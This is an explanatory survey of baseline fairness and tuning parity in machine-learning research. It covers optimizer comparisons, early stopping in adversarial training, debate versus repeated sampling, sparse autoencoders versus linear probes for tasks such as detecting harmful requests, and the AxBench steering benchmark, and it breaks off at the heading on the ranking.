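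Optimizers are the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. One of them, Adam, behaves like a simpler one, momentum, when a constant called ε is very large. A fully tuned Adam therefore can't do worse than momentum, which gives a mathematical check on comparisons between the two. Earlier papers had nevertheless reported that Adam did worse. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) reproduced a sample of those results and then widened the search for good settings. In one case four optimizers ended up nearly equal, and in another the ranking reversed. The best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, but most papers had left it at its default. Some differences between optimizers were real, however. On one large language task, Adam reached the target in only 60% as many steps as momentum.

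Choi and colleagues also show why identical search ranges don't guarantee tuning parity. Settings with the same name can have different units in different optimizers, so a range that suits one may exclude every good value for another. They chose a separate range for each optimizer after preliminary experiments, and they acknowledge that the effort behind such a choice is hard to quantify. Once they had good ranges, fewer than 20 trials often gave results similar to those of the full search. A paper that reports "20 trials each" may therefore omit most of the tuning effort, because it doesn't count the work of choosing the ranges.

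Even when two models get equal tuning budgets, which one wins can depend on the size of the budget. In Dodge and colleagues' comparison of text classifiers, the logistic regression had the higher expected score at budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network had the higher score at larger budgets. They also re-tuned four models from a paper on textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The paper's own model needed about 20 trials for its expected score to reach the published one, while the simplest baseline needed two. More tuning raised all four above their published scores. These figures suggest that the baseline was originally tuned less, but they can't prove it because the original authors hadn't reported how they tuned the models.

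### Adversarial training and when to stop it

Adversarial training is a defence against small, deliberate changes to an image that cause a classifier to mislabel it. In the standard version, an attack algorithm alters each training image in several small steps to maximize the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered image. Researchers measure success by robust error, the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack.

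*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that robust error often falls to a minimum midway through training and then rises. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the error was 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and 51.4% by the end. A newer algorithm, TRADES, had a published error of 43.4%, measured on an early checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. This was a large improvement only when compared with the 51.4% from the end of training.

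| Robust error | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES, as rerun by Rice and colleagues | 44.1% | 50.6% |

TRADES and standard training are within one percentage point of each other when both are measured at their best checkpoints or both at the end of training. Comparing TRADES at its best checkpoint with standard training at its end produces a gap of eight points. Rice and colleagues report that early stopping matched the gains of virtually all recent algorithms of this kind, although adding unlabelled data sometimes did better at particular checkpoints. They chose the best checkpoints using test results, as was done for the published TRADES figure, so both 43.2% and 44.1% are optimistic. Using a separate validation set would avoid this.

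Stopping time is thus a setting like any other, and tuning it takes unusually little compute, since one training run supplies every candidate. Recent results still depend on it. A new method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) performs about as well as its baselines when all of them stop early, and clearly better only at the last checkpoint. Reporting both results shows readers that the method's advantage is not having to choose a stopping point. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found the same late rise in error with a newer optimizer and recommends stopping by robust validation accuracy, which requires no extra training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) applied a similar rule to every model it compared.

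Other additions to the baseline that take little compute can matter as much. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented over twenty methods for speeding up adversarial training. Against a demanding set of attacks on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training classified 44.3% of images correctly. Averaging the network's weights over the course of training raised this to 50.5% and took about 1% more time. NuAT, one of the fast methods, reached 50.1%, so it looks almost six points more robust than the plain baseline. It is slightly less robust than the averaged baseline but takes only 42% of the time, so its real advantage is speed.

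Even that saving depends on whether the team counts tuning runs. *SORA* (2026) argues that if a fast method needs several training runs to find good settings, a researcher could use the slower method from the start. Pan and Yao timed a fast method called LIET at about 2,600 seconds and weight-averaged standard training at about 7,000, so three LIET runs would take longer than one run of the slower method, assuming the slower method needs no tuning. A team could also reuse settings from another dataset, but *SORA* found that for one rival method, ELLE, no settings worked on both CIFAR-10 and a medical dataset.

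Partial parity is common in this field. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) used the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay for every method. It tuned its own extra setting on validation data but took the baselines' other settings from their original papers. Those values may be good, but they were chosen for a different training set-up.

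### Debate against repeated sampling

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own. This usually takes two or three rounds, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Safety researchers also study debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems. The natural baseline is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers from one model and takes the most common one. Three debaters over three rounds produce nine answers, so comparing debate with a single answer gives it eight extra attempts. According to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), several early debate papers did not try to equalise compute.

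Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the matched comparison on 23 small and medium-sized open models. Averaged over four tasks in arithmetic, mathematics and general knowledge, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and a vote over nine independent answers 84.8%. Voting therefore achieved debate's four-point gain over a single answer without any discussion. Teams of different models scored 1.04 points lower (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61) than votes among the same models in the same proportions.

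The budgets matched only in the number of answers and, roughly, in the amount of text generated. Debaters also have to read one another's answers, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and took 1.6 times as long. At equal total tokens, repeated sampling could have drawn about 30 answers instead of nine. But models use less compute to read a token than to write one, so a count of total tokens overstates the compute debate uses. If the two methods perform similarly, the choice of unit could determine which one comes out ahead.

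Debate appeared to be 1.8 points behind until Ferreira and colleagues fixed a bug in which long debates exceeded some models' context windows. Critics who rerun someone else's method can handicap it by accident, just as its inventors can handicap the baseline.

Theory gives some reason to expect debate to tie with or lose to repeated sampling at equal compute. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), each of n debaters uses (n − 1)m tokens of a fixed budget to read messages of length m from the others, while an independent solver can use those tokens for reasoning. If more reasoning brings accuracy closer to a ceiling, repeated sampling does at least as well as debate unless reading other answers raises that ceiling. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) summarises another theoretical result, which treats the debaters' belief in the correct answer as a martingale, a quantity whose expected value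 stays the same from one round to the next. In practice, debaters sometimes correct one another. In ten mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues studied, the first exchange raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%, and later rounds added nothing.

Not all experiments favour sampling. *Statistical Scouting* found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) tested a debate variant that adds a memory of past experience, and on average it beat a vote over nine samples on all three models. That was a strong baseline, since voting over nine samples had done better than voting over three or six. But plain sampling has no such memory, so the two methods may have had different amounts of information even though they used the same number of answers.

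*Sample More, Reflect Less* extends the comparison to Self-Refine and Reflexion, two techniques in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. Both performed worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. These results leave open whether debate helps people supervise AI. Ferreira and colleagues note that debate has succeeded most clearly in research on supervision when one party has information that another lacks, and a vote on exam questions doesn't test that situation.

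### Reused tools, free labels and written prompts

A sparse autoencoder is expensive to train once, and researchers can then use it for many tasks. Let T be its training cost, s the cost of finding and checking a latent for one concept, and p the cost of building a probe for that concept, including the labels. Over k concepts the autoencoder costs T + ks and the probes cost kp, so the autoencoder is cheaper only when

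k > T / (p − s)

If training an autoencoder costs $90,000, building a probe costs $200, and finding and checking a latent costs $20 (all invented figures), the autoencoder breaks even at 500 concepts. If a latent costs as much as a probe, the autoencoder never pays for itself, however often people use it. Probes need very little compute, so any saving must come mainly from labels.

The right value of T depends on whether the reader has to train the autoencoder. A team that downloads a released one, such as one from the Gemma Scope collection, can reasonably set T to zero, but a laboratory deciding whether to train autoencoders for its next model has to count all the training compute, including failed runs. A paper can serve both readers by reporting T separately and stating the assumed number of uses.

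Whether a method and its baselines need the same supervision depends on what the paper claims. If a team has labels and wants the best detector of harmful requests, a supervised probe is a fair baseline for an unsupervised method, because any sensible user would train one. That user would probably also try several methods and keep the best, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding sparse autoencoders to a pool of other methods improved the result. If the paper claims that a method can find concepts nobody thought to label, a supervised probe can't do the task, so the relevant baselines are other unsupervised methods or asking the model directly.

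An unsupervised method can also become supervised after training, when a researcher uses labelled examples to choose among an autoencoder's latents. With so many latents to choose from, some may match the labels by chance. Suppose that each of the 73,728 latents in one of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders was meaningless and matched a yes-or-no label half the time, independently of the others. With 16 labelled examples, an average of about 1.1 latents would match every label (73,728 / 2¹⁶), and with 20 examples about 0.07. Real latents are active far less than half the time, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show why the selected latent needs to be tested on fresh examples. For supervision parity, the probe should get the same labels the researcher used to choose the latent. These labels can help a good deal. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) improved steering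 with sparse autoencoders by using labelled data to select the latents.

Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline for steering, since developers train language models to follow instructions. The complaint is somewhat reasonable if the question is which technique gets more out of the same training effort, but it matters little to someone who already has the finished model and wants it to talk about baseball, because the instruction training is already done.

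Nobody has established how much prompt-writing equals a hyperparameter search. Counting each prompt that a team scores on validation data as one trial is a start, but it doesn't account for what an experienced writer brings to the first draft. Choi and colleagues had the same problem with search ranges. Counting hours of work would capture some of the difference, though an expert gets more done in an hour than a beginner. A more repeatable option is to have a language model write n prompts independently, try n random settings of the steering method, and keep the best of each on validation data. The expected-maximum formula then applies to both methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the steering prompts in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments, so this would be a small extension of their work. A prompt trial and a steering trial would still use different amounts of compute.

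### Stated budgets, curves and seeds

Authors can leave some of these choices to readers by reporting how much tuning and compute they used. Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting the range searched for each setting, the number of trials, the search method, the average running time and the validation score corresponding to each test score. They checked 50 random papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing. Of these, 74% reported the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the search ranges. Readers of most of these papers could therefore reuse the best settings without knowing how much searching it took to find them.

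When exact parity is impossible, the baseline should have the larger budget. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method wins with the smaller budget, increasing that budget wouldn't change the conclusion. A larger budget could fully explain a method's win. *Think More or Read More?* follows this logic in one comparison by raising the single model's limit to 8,192 tokens "to give the single agent every advantage". Where different units of budget favour different methods, as with debate, authors can report the result in each unit.

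A curve of expected score against budget is more informative than any single comparison. It would reveal the false gain in the worked example, because two identical methods have the same curve. The mean strength of Ellington and colleagues' automatic baselines on nine tasks also rose with budget, from 0.88 after one attempt to 0.90 for the best of five, 0.92 after ten rounds of revision and 0.96 after up to five hours of revision. The increases weren't statistically significant. The agents in the longer revision runs could also read documentation that usually gave the published score, so the extra time may not explain the whole increase.

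Training with several random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance elements, shows how much of a difference is due to luck. Melis and colleagues found that chance moved perplexity by about 0.4 on the Penn Treebank, and they treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The re-tuned LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS exceeds that threshold. Some methods vary far more. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, ELLE averaged 32.5% accuracy under the strongest attacks over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, so at least one run probably collapsed. A paper that reported only a good run would have made ELLE look competitive. Choosing the best of 50 seeds is the same search as in the worked example, except that only the seed changes, so authors should report the average and the spread.

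## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes, and the calls that followed

In 2025 two research groups each compared sparse autoencoders with a well-tuned linear probe on a task that people outside interpretability care about. Most earlier work on sparse autoencoders had lacked this kind of test. The autoencoders mostly did no better than the probes.

### Hopes and internal scores, 2023–2024

Sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* and a paper by Cunningham and colleagues showed that people could interpret many of the latents. In a 2025 forum post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe the most ambitious hope as being that the latents would be a canonical set of the true concepts inside a model. A commenter on the post connects this hope with "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and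 accurate account of what a model computes. Other researchers would have settled for a rough picture that helped them debug a strange behaviour or notice a deceptive one.

Researchers had no known correct latents to compare against, so they relied on internal scores. Besides reconstruction error and sparsity, they measured how much worse a language model became at predicting text when they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They also scored each latent for interpretability. A language model wrote a description of the latent based on passages that activated it, then used the description to estimate how strongly other passages would activate the latent. The score was the correlation between the estimated and actual activations.

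Averaging these interpretability scores across latents can mislead, as Smith and colleagues show with an extreme case. Suppose an autoencoder has 100,000 latents (the numbers are invented), of which 97,000 each respond to one pair of words, while the other 3,000 do all the reconstruction and mean nothing to a human. The average score would be excellent, even though almost any sentence would activate mostly unreadable latents. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active.

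Tests of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks were rare. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, list three promising results from 2024: removing bias from a classifier, finding misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code. Each was a single case study, and the baselines varied in rigour. The group knew of only two negative results. In one, latents were worse than ordinary neurons at separating facts about geography. In the other, simpler methods were better than sparse autoencoders at removing knowledge about biological weapons.

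### Why a sparse probe might generalise better

Probing was a good test of sparse autoencoders because researchers already use linear probes to detect properties that matter for safety, and because probing scores are hard to fake. Both groups also thought autoencoders might have an advantage on this task.

Smith and colleagues explain the expected advantage by distinguishing noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern peculiar to the training examples, and a probe with enough data ignores it. A spurious correlation holds throughout one data source but fails elsewhere. For example, if only the harmless requests in a dataset include questions, a probe can raise its score by detecting question marks. The true signal holds both in that source and elsewhere. An ordinary linear probe can put some weight on every dimension of the activations, so it can use many faint spurious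 correlations. A probe limited to a few latents can use fewer of them. If one latent stands for danger and another for violence, the probe should choose those two and generalise better.

Kantamneni and colleagues built such probes, known as SAE probes (SAE is short for sparse autoencoder), in two steps. For each latent i they calculated the difference between its average activation on positive and negative training examples:

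gapᵢ = |mean(zᵢ on positive examples) − mean(zᵢ on negative examples)|

They kept the k latents with the largest gaps, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those alone.

### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and ran them on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with published autoencoders. Some tasks looked easy, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. Others were harder, such as whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence entails another. The probes took as input the model's activations at the last token of each text.

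The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the data's main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each method got ten hyperparameter settings. The SAE probes used only logistic regression, but they came in several versions, built from autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents.

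With so many versions, one SAE probe will often have the top test score by luck. Kantamneni and Engels were at first encouraged by wins on noisy datasets that they had found by taking the best test score, and the wins disappeared when they had to choose a method beforehand. Their solution, the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner who can't see the test data. The practitioner trains every available method, picks the one with the best validation score, and gets whatever test score that method earns. The value of SAE probes is the change when they join the pool:

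gain = test AUROC of the choice from baselines and SAE probes − test AUROC of the choice from baselines alone

The gain can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data. A practitioner who chooses by validation score switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on test data.

This method requires validation data that resembles the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues no longer had such data when they corrupted the labels or changed the kind of text, so in those cases they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

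| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Pool with and without SAE probes | Selected on 14 of 113 datasets; average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Pool with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Pool with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
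| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Different kind of test text, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The design isn't perfectly neutral. The group chose the layer where the baselines did best, which may have hurt the SAE probes, but it also chose k and the autoencoders partly by their test scores and broke ties in favour of SAE probes. Adding several SAE probes also gave the practitioner more chances to pick one that had done well on validation data by luck. That can't explain the whole result, because the best SAE probe also averaged below the baseline in direct comparisons under all the conditions. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes again gave no average advantage, although they did well on a few datasets. The group didn't repeat the shifted-data test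 on that model.

To test whether better autoencoders would change the outcome, Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, so more than a year of work on the internal scores had brought little measurable progress on this task.

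The shifted data gave the clearest evidence against the expected advantage. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its description mentioned living rooms and parlours, so a person who had read only the description would have expected it to transfer.

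Spurious latents explained less of the failure. The group had a language model use latents' descriptions to rank eight of them by relevance to each of three tasks, then dropped the least relevant ones. Scores on shifted data rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than they had fallen because of the shift, and pruning failed on the third. In the living-room task, the latent ranked last, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had the best score on the French text, though it reached only 0.65.

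### Finding faults in data

A person can look up what an SAE probe's latents respond to, which is an advantage that AUROC doesn't measure. Kantamneni and colleagues used this to look for faults in their datasets, and for a while the results favoured autoencoders.

One dataset labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it contradicted the labels were ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". The group then asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences. Their majority vote disagreed with the official label 25% of the time, compared with 13% in an earlier check by human speakers. But the researchers also found the mislabelled sentences by looking at where an ordinary logistic regression most confidently disagreed with the labels.

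The latent still had an advantage on the sentences whose official labels the three models rejected. There it did better than a probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression. A classifier that had learned the official labels perfectly would score zero on this test, so the test favors classifiers that haven't learned them. A single latent has very little capacity to learn label errors, which could be useful when labels are unreliable. But across all the sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate at judging grammar by the corrected labels.

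Another dataset contains human and ChatGPT text. A latent that mainly responds to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, and the researchers found that the ChatGPT passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Again a baseline led to the same discovery, since the logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over millions of tokens of ordinary text. In three datasets of news topics, a single latent reached about 0.99, apparently by responding to the length of the text.

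Autoencoders still made the work easier, because Neuronpedia, a public website, already had descriptions of the latents, whereas the baseline required the researchers to build their own search. A comparison under a time limit might well favour autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues also expect the baseline to reveal only the pattern that matters most to a probe, while separate latents could reveal several. Their experiments don't test whether the second or third pattern is often important.

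### Pooling over a whole text

The best-known positive result on probing came from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines at detecting a biological-weapons topic in synthetic data. They took each latent's highest activation across all tokens in the text (max-pooling) and trained the classifier on those maxima. Max-pooling can catch a concept that appears early in a long prompt and has faded from the activations by the last token.

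They did the same to the baseline, taking the maximum of each dimension of the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this made the baseline weak. A latent's maximum has a meaning because a latent is supposed to stand for one concept, whereas a single dimension of the raw activations usually doesn't stand for anything. In their tests, this pooling worked poorly on raw activations.

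They built a stronger baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns where in the text to look as well as what to look for:

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights w are the softmax of xₜ · q over all tokens

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, q and v are learned vectors, and the softmax turns the values xₜ · q into positive weights that add up to 1. They counted how often the SAE side did better on a random sample of 60 of the datasets.

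| SAE side | Baseline side | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of last token and max-pooled | Better of last token and attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last row, each side used the version with the best validation score. The strong baseline removed more than half of the autoencoders' apparent wins, though the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% of 60 datasets is only about six or seven datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have Anthropic's dataset and couldn't rule out that it was in the minority on which autoencoders do win.

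Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. They pooled latents over tokens, reduced each one to on or off, and used all of them instead of a selection, but their baseline used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added the on-or-off step to their pooled probes, performance got worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because the studies also differ in their classifiers and in how they select latents. It accepts, however, that the attention-pooled probe reduced the autoencoders' apparent advantage within Kantamneni and colleagues' study.

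### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied one task in more detail, detecting that a user wants help with something harmful. They wanted probes that would generalise to out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Some prompts disguised a harmful request with a jailbreak, a text meant to get round a model's refusals, while others contained alarming text but an innocent request. The OOD set came from different sources and used types of disguise that were absent from the training data. They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

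A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Probes on a single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. An SAE probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did nearly as well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the OOD set. The team had predicted that the sparse probe would be the one to transfer well.

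After disappointing first results, the team tried to improve the autoencoders. The published ones had been trained on ordinary text, so they might have lacked latents for concepts specific to conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. Training new ones from scratch on chat data did about as well, and several other variations made no clear difference. The team put more effort into the losing method than authors usually do, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for the loss.

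The team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, to check whether the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The score fell by only 0.0018 on in-distribution test data but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned autoencoder. An autoencoder with a small reconstruction error can therefore still lose information that a probe needs to generalise, and a test on in-distribution data would hardly reveal the loss.

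As in the other study, latents helped reveal a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless source contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. They admit that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", since the linear probe benefited from a dataset that autoencoders had helped to clean. They think they could have found the problem without autoencoders given more time, perhaps by Kantamneni and colleagues' method, but they aren't sure they would have.

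### What the loss proved

The linear probe's score was near-perfect, so an autoencoder could at best tie it on this task. The team would have found even a near-tie encouraging if the autoencoder had reached it in a different way. The team's result is good evidence that linear probes detect harmful requests effectively and with little compute, but a harder task would have better tested whether autoencoders ever add anything.

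Smith and colleagues had also become unsure that even an ideal autoencoder should outperform linear probes. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, especially since it partly depends on the labellers' values. In that case, a sparse probe would fail even if every latent matched a concept the model uses. Alternatively, the concept may be simple, but the autoencoder may have learned it badly or missed part of it. Or the latents for spurious patterns may be as clean as those for the true signal, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not favour the true signal. Better training could help if the autoencoders were poorly trained, but the problem is more fundamental if the concepts people care about don't correspond to small groups of latents. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly right.

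A commenter on the post made the related objection that the model might have its own concept that overlaps almost completely with the benchmark's idea of harmful intent without being identical. An autoencoder that found the model's concept would lose to a probe that had learned the benchmark's, although the model's concept is arguably what interpretability should look for. The commenter suggested predicting the model's later behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse. That would be a fairer test of whether latents reflect how a model works, but somebody who needs to catch harmful requests today would still want the linear probe.

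The team didn't think its own result was enough reason to change direction. It was also influenced by Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the earlier failure to remove weapons knowledge, Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, and AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods beat autoencoders at steering. The few successes with clear baselines mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were a large step forward, convincing wins "should not be so hard to find".

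The team therefore gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and moved to other subjects, including comparing versions of a model and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They speculated that the field had over-invested in autoencoders, but they kept them as a tool and still supported research on specific known flaws rather than more work on reconstruction and sparsity scores. They later adopted a broader policy of trying simple methods first.

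### Searching for unknown concepts

Both studies began with a concept that people had already named and labelled. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results are limited to such cases. They distinguish tasks where the concept is an input, such as probing and steering, from tasks where it is the output. For example, a health researcher might use an autoencoder to find which features of patients' records predict an outcome, without listing candidates beforehand.

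This is a good reason not to generalise from probing to every use of autoencoders, but their use for discovery needs baselines too. In a comment below the DeepMind post, one researcher agrees that autoencoders may be useful for generating hypotheses, but doubts that anyone has shown they do this better than the alternatives. Some alternatives need no access to a model's internals, and some avoid the heavy initial computation of training an autoencoder. In one small comparison, autoencoders revealed the dataset faults first and more conveniently, but a simpler method could reveal them too.

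A concept can also be known but hard to label. Another commenter, who had worked on the 2024 study of bias in classifiers, thinks interpretability has most to offer in such cases. In that study, the researchers removed a classifier's reliance on gender without any labelled data that isolated gender, a restriction few other methods can work under. But the commenter acknowledges that deleting certain words from the text also performed well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

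Results from 2026 have mostly confirmed the gap on known concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations in which the true features are known exactly, so faulty labels can't explain the gap. Logistic regression detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect). The best autoencoder design peaked at about 0.88. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats older autoencoders on the probing tasks in SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' wider set of 113 datasets. Korznikov and colleagues found that with five latents per probe, their partly random autoencoders came within 3–8% of fully trained ones, so even a good probing score is weak evidence of what training added.

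*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, two different combinations of concepts can produce the same activations. When the two combinations call for different labels, no linear probe can get both right, but this may not show up in training if the data doesn't include both. The paper proposes sparse coding, which searches for a small set of concepts to explain each activation vector, whereas a standard sparse autoencoder computes its latents in a single pass. In the paper's examples, sparse coding recovers the hidden concepts and autoencoders don't. If this also holds in large language models, the problem is how autoencoders find concepts, and the idea that a few concepts explain each activation vector could still be right.

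### Calls for stronger baselines

The complaint about baselines is older than these results. In an October 2024 talk, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger said that researchers weren't eager enough to compare steering with fine-tuning and prompting. Someone who wants an angry model can train it on angry text or ask it to be angry. He had not yet seen a case where steering was clearly the better choice, and he thought the field should find one before pursuing it much further. He also asked researchers to state their criteria for success in advance, so that they would have to admit failure if they fell short.

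Geiger predicted that autoencoders would lose to supervised methods on known concepts. He argued that anyone who can specify what a feature should do already has the data to train a supervised method, which will find a better feature. He had an interest in this conclusion because he was developing competing supervised techniques at the time, but the following year's probing results supported it.

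Kantamneni and Engels had wanted autoencoders to win, but they reached a similar view. Several times, as with the dataset faults and the pooled probes, a promising result shrank or disappeared when they built a better baseline. In their paper with colleagues, they accept that further optimisation might let SAE probes beat the baselines they used, provided that researchers put equivalent effort into the baselines (tuning parity). They present the study as one carefully tested data point rather than a verdict on autoencoders in general.

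In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether its insights lead to useful decisions or changes outside the field. They criticise comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". Their checklist covers whether a contribution surpasses standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, generalises across settings, and leaves a model's other abilities intact. For example, an autoencoder that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often would be compared with a well-aimed prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. They don't demand immediate applications from exploratory work.

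The two probing studies only partly meet this standard. All five of Kantamneni and colleagues' baselines take a model's activations as input, and so does the linear probe in DeepMind's test. The studies show that an autoencoder adds little for someone already reading activations, but not that reading activations is better than asking a language model whether a request is harmful. The probe takes less compute to run, which may be reason enough to prefer it. Researchers would have to include prompting among the baselines to establish that the probe is also more accurate.

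## Benchmarks that ship with baselines

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) added the comparison missing from the two probing studies by testing prompting and fine-tuning on the same benchmark as methods that read or alter activations. They also released the data, the code and some of the trained baselines, so that later authors could add a new method without rebuilding the comparison.

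### How a baseline suite changes the incentives

When a benchmark comes with baseline scores, authors save no time by omitting them. Someone else has already tuned the baselines, usually with no stake in the new method. Omissions are also easy to spot, because a reviewer who knows the benchmark knows which rows its results table should have. In the invented model of peer review, authors stopped gaining from neglecting baselines once reviewers caught about one neglected baseline in three, and most reviewers would notice a missing row. Authors can still choose a benchmark that lacks the baseline they want to avoid, or tune their own method on the test itself.

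Published scores have little effect if nobody expects authors to use them, as the decade of weak retrieval baselines showed. Ritzert's results suggest that a visible, current ranking helps more than an archive. A benchmark suite can also spread its own mistakes, as TabZilla did.

### What AxBench measures

AxBench starts from a list of concepts described in plain words, such as "references to academic papers and their formatting". Wu and colleagues took the list from Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, Google's published autoencoders. Language models wrote most of these descriptions. The benchmark covers the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers per model and 500 concepts per layer.

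For each concept, the methods that need training data get the same 144 examples, half positive and half negative. To make a positive example, GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction while working the concept into its answer. The negative examples are the Gemma model's ordinary answers to other instructions. The training data for one concept costs less than a cent. The test set of about 72 examples per concept also contains hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For the concept of roots in mathematics, a hard negative might mention the root of a plant.

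The first task is concept detection. Each method scores a passage for the presence of the concept, and Wu and colleagues compute the AUROC. For the prompting baseline, they ask GPT-4o-mini to rate how strongly the concept is present.

In the second task, steering, the Gemma model has to answer everyday instructions while working in the concept. The prompting baseline adds a request to do this, written by GPT-4o-mini, before the instruction. For steering methods, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions per concept and try 14 steering strengths. They choose the strength that scores best on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five.

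GPT-4o-mini then grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept is present (c), whether the answer relates to the instruction (i), and whether the text is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it is zero if any of the three grades is zero.

In one example, the model had to explain natural selection while expressing "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted model compared evolution to a master artist at work, and its response got grades of 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. With a sparse autoencoder latent turned up, the model wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success" and praised the attendees. This response got grades of 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2.

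An answer with no zero grades scores at least 1, so averages below 1 mostly reflect how often a method failed completely. Sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165, which means at least 83% of their steered answers scored zero.

### The ranking

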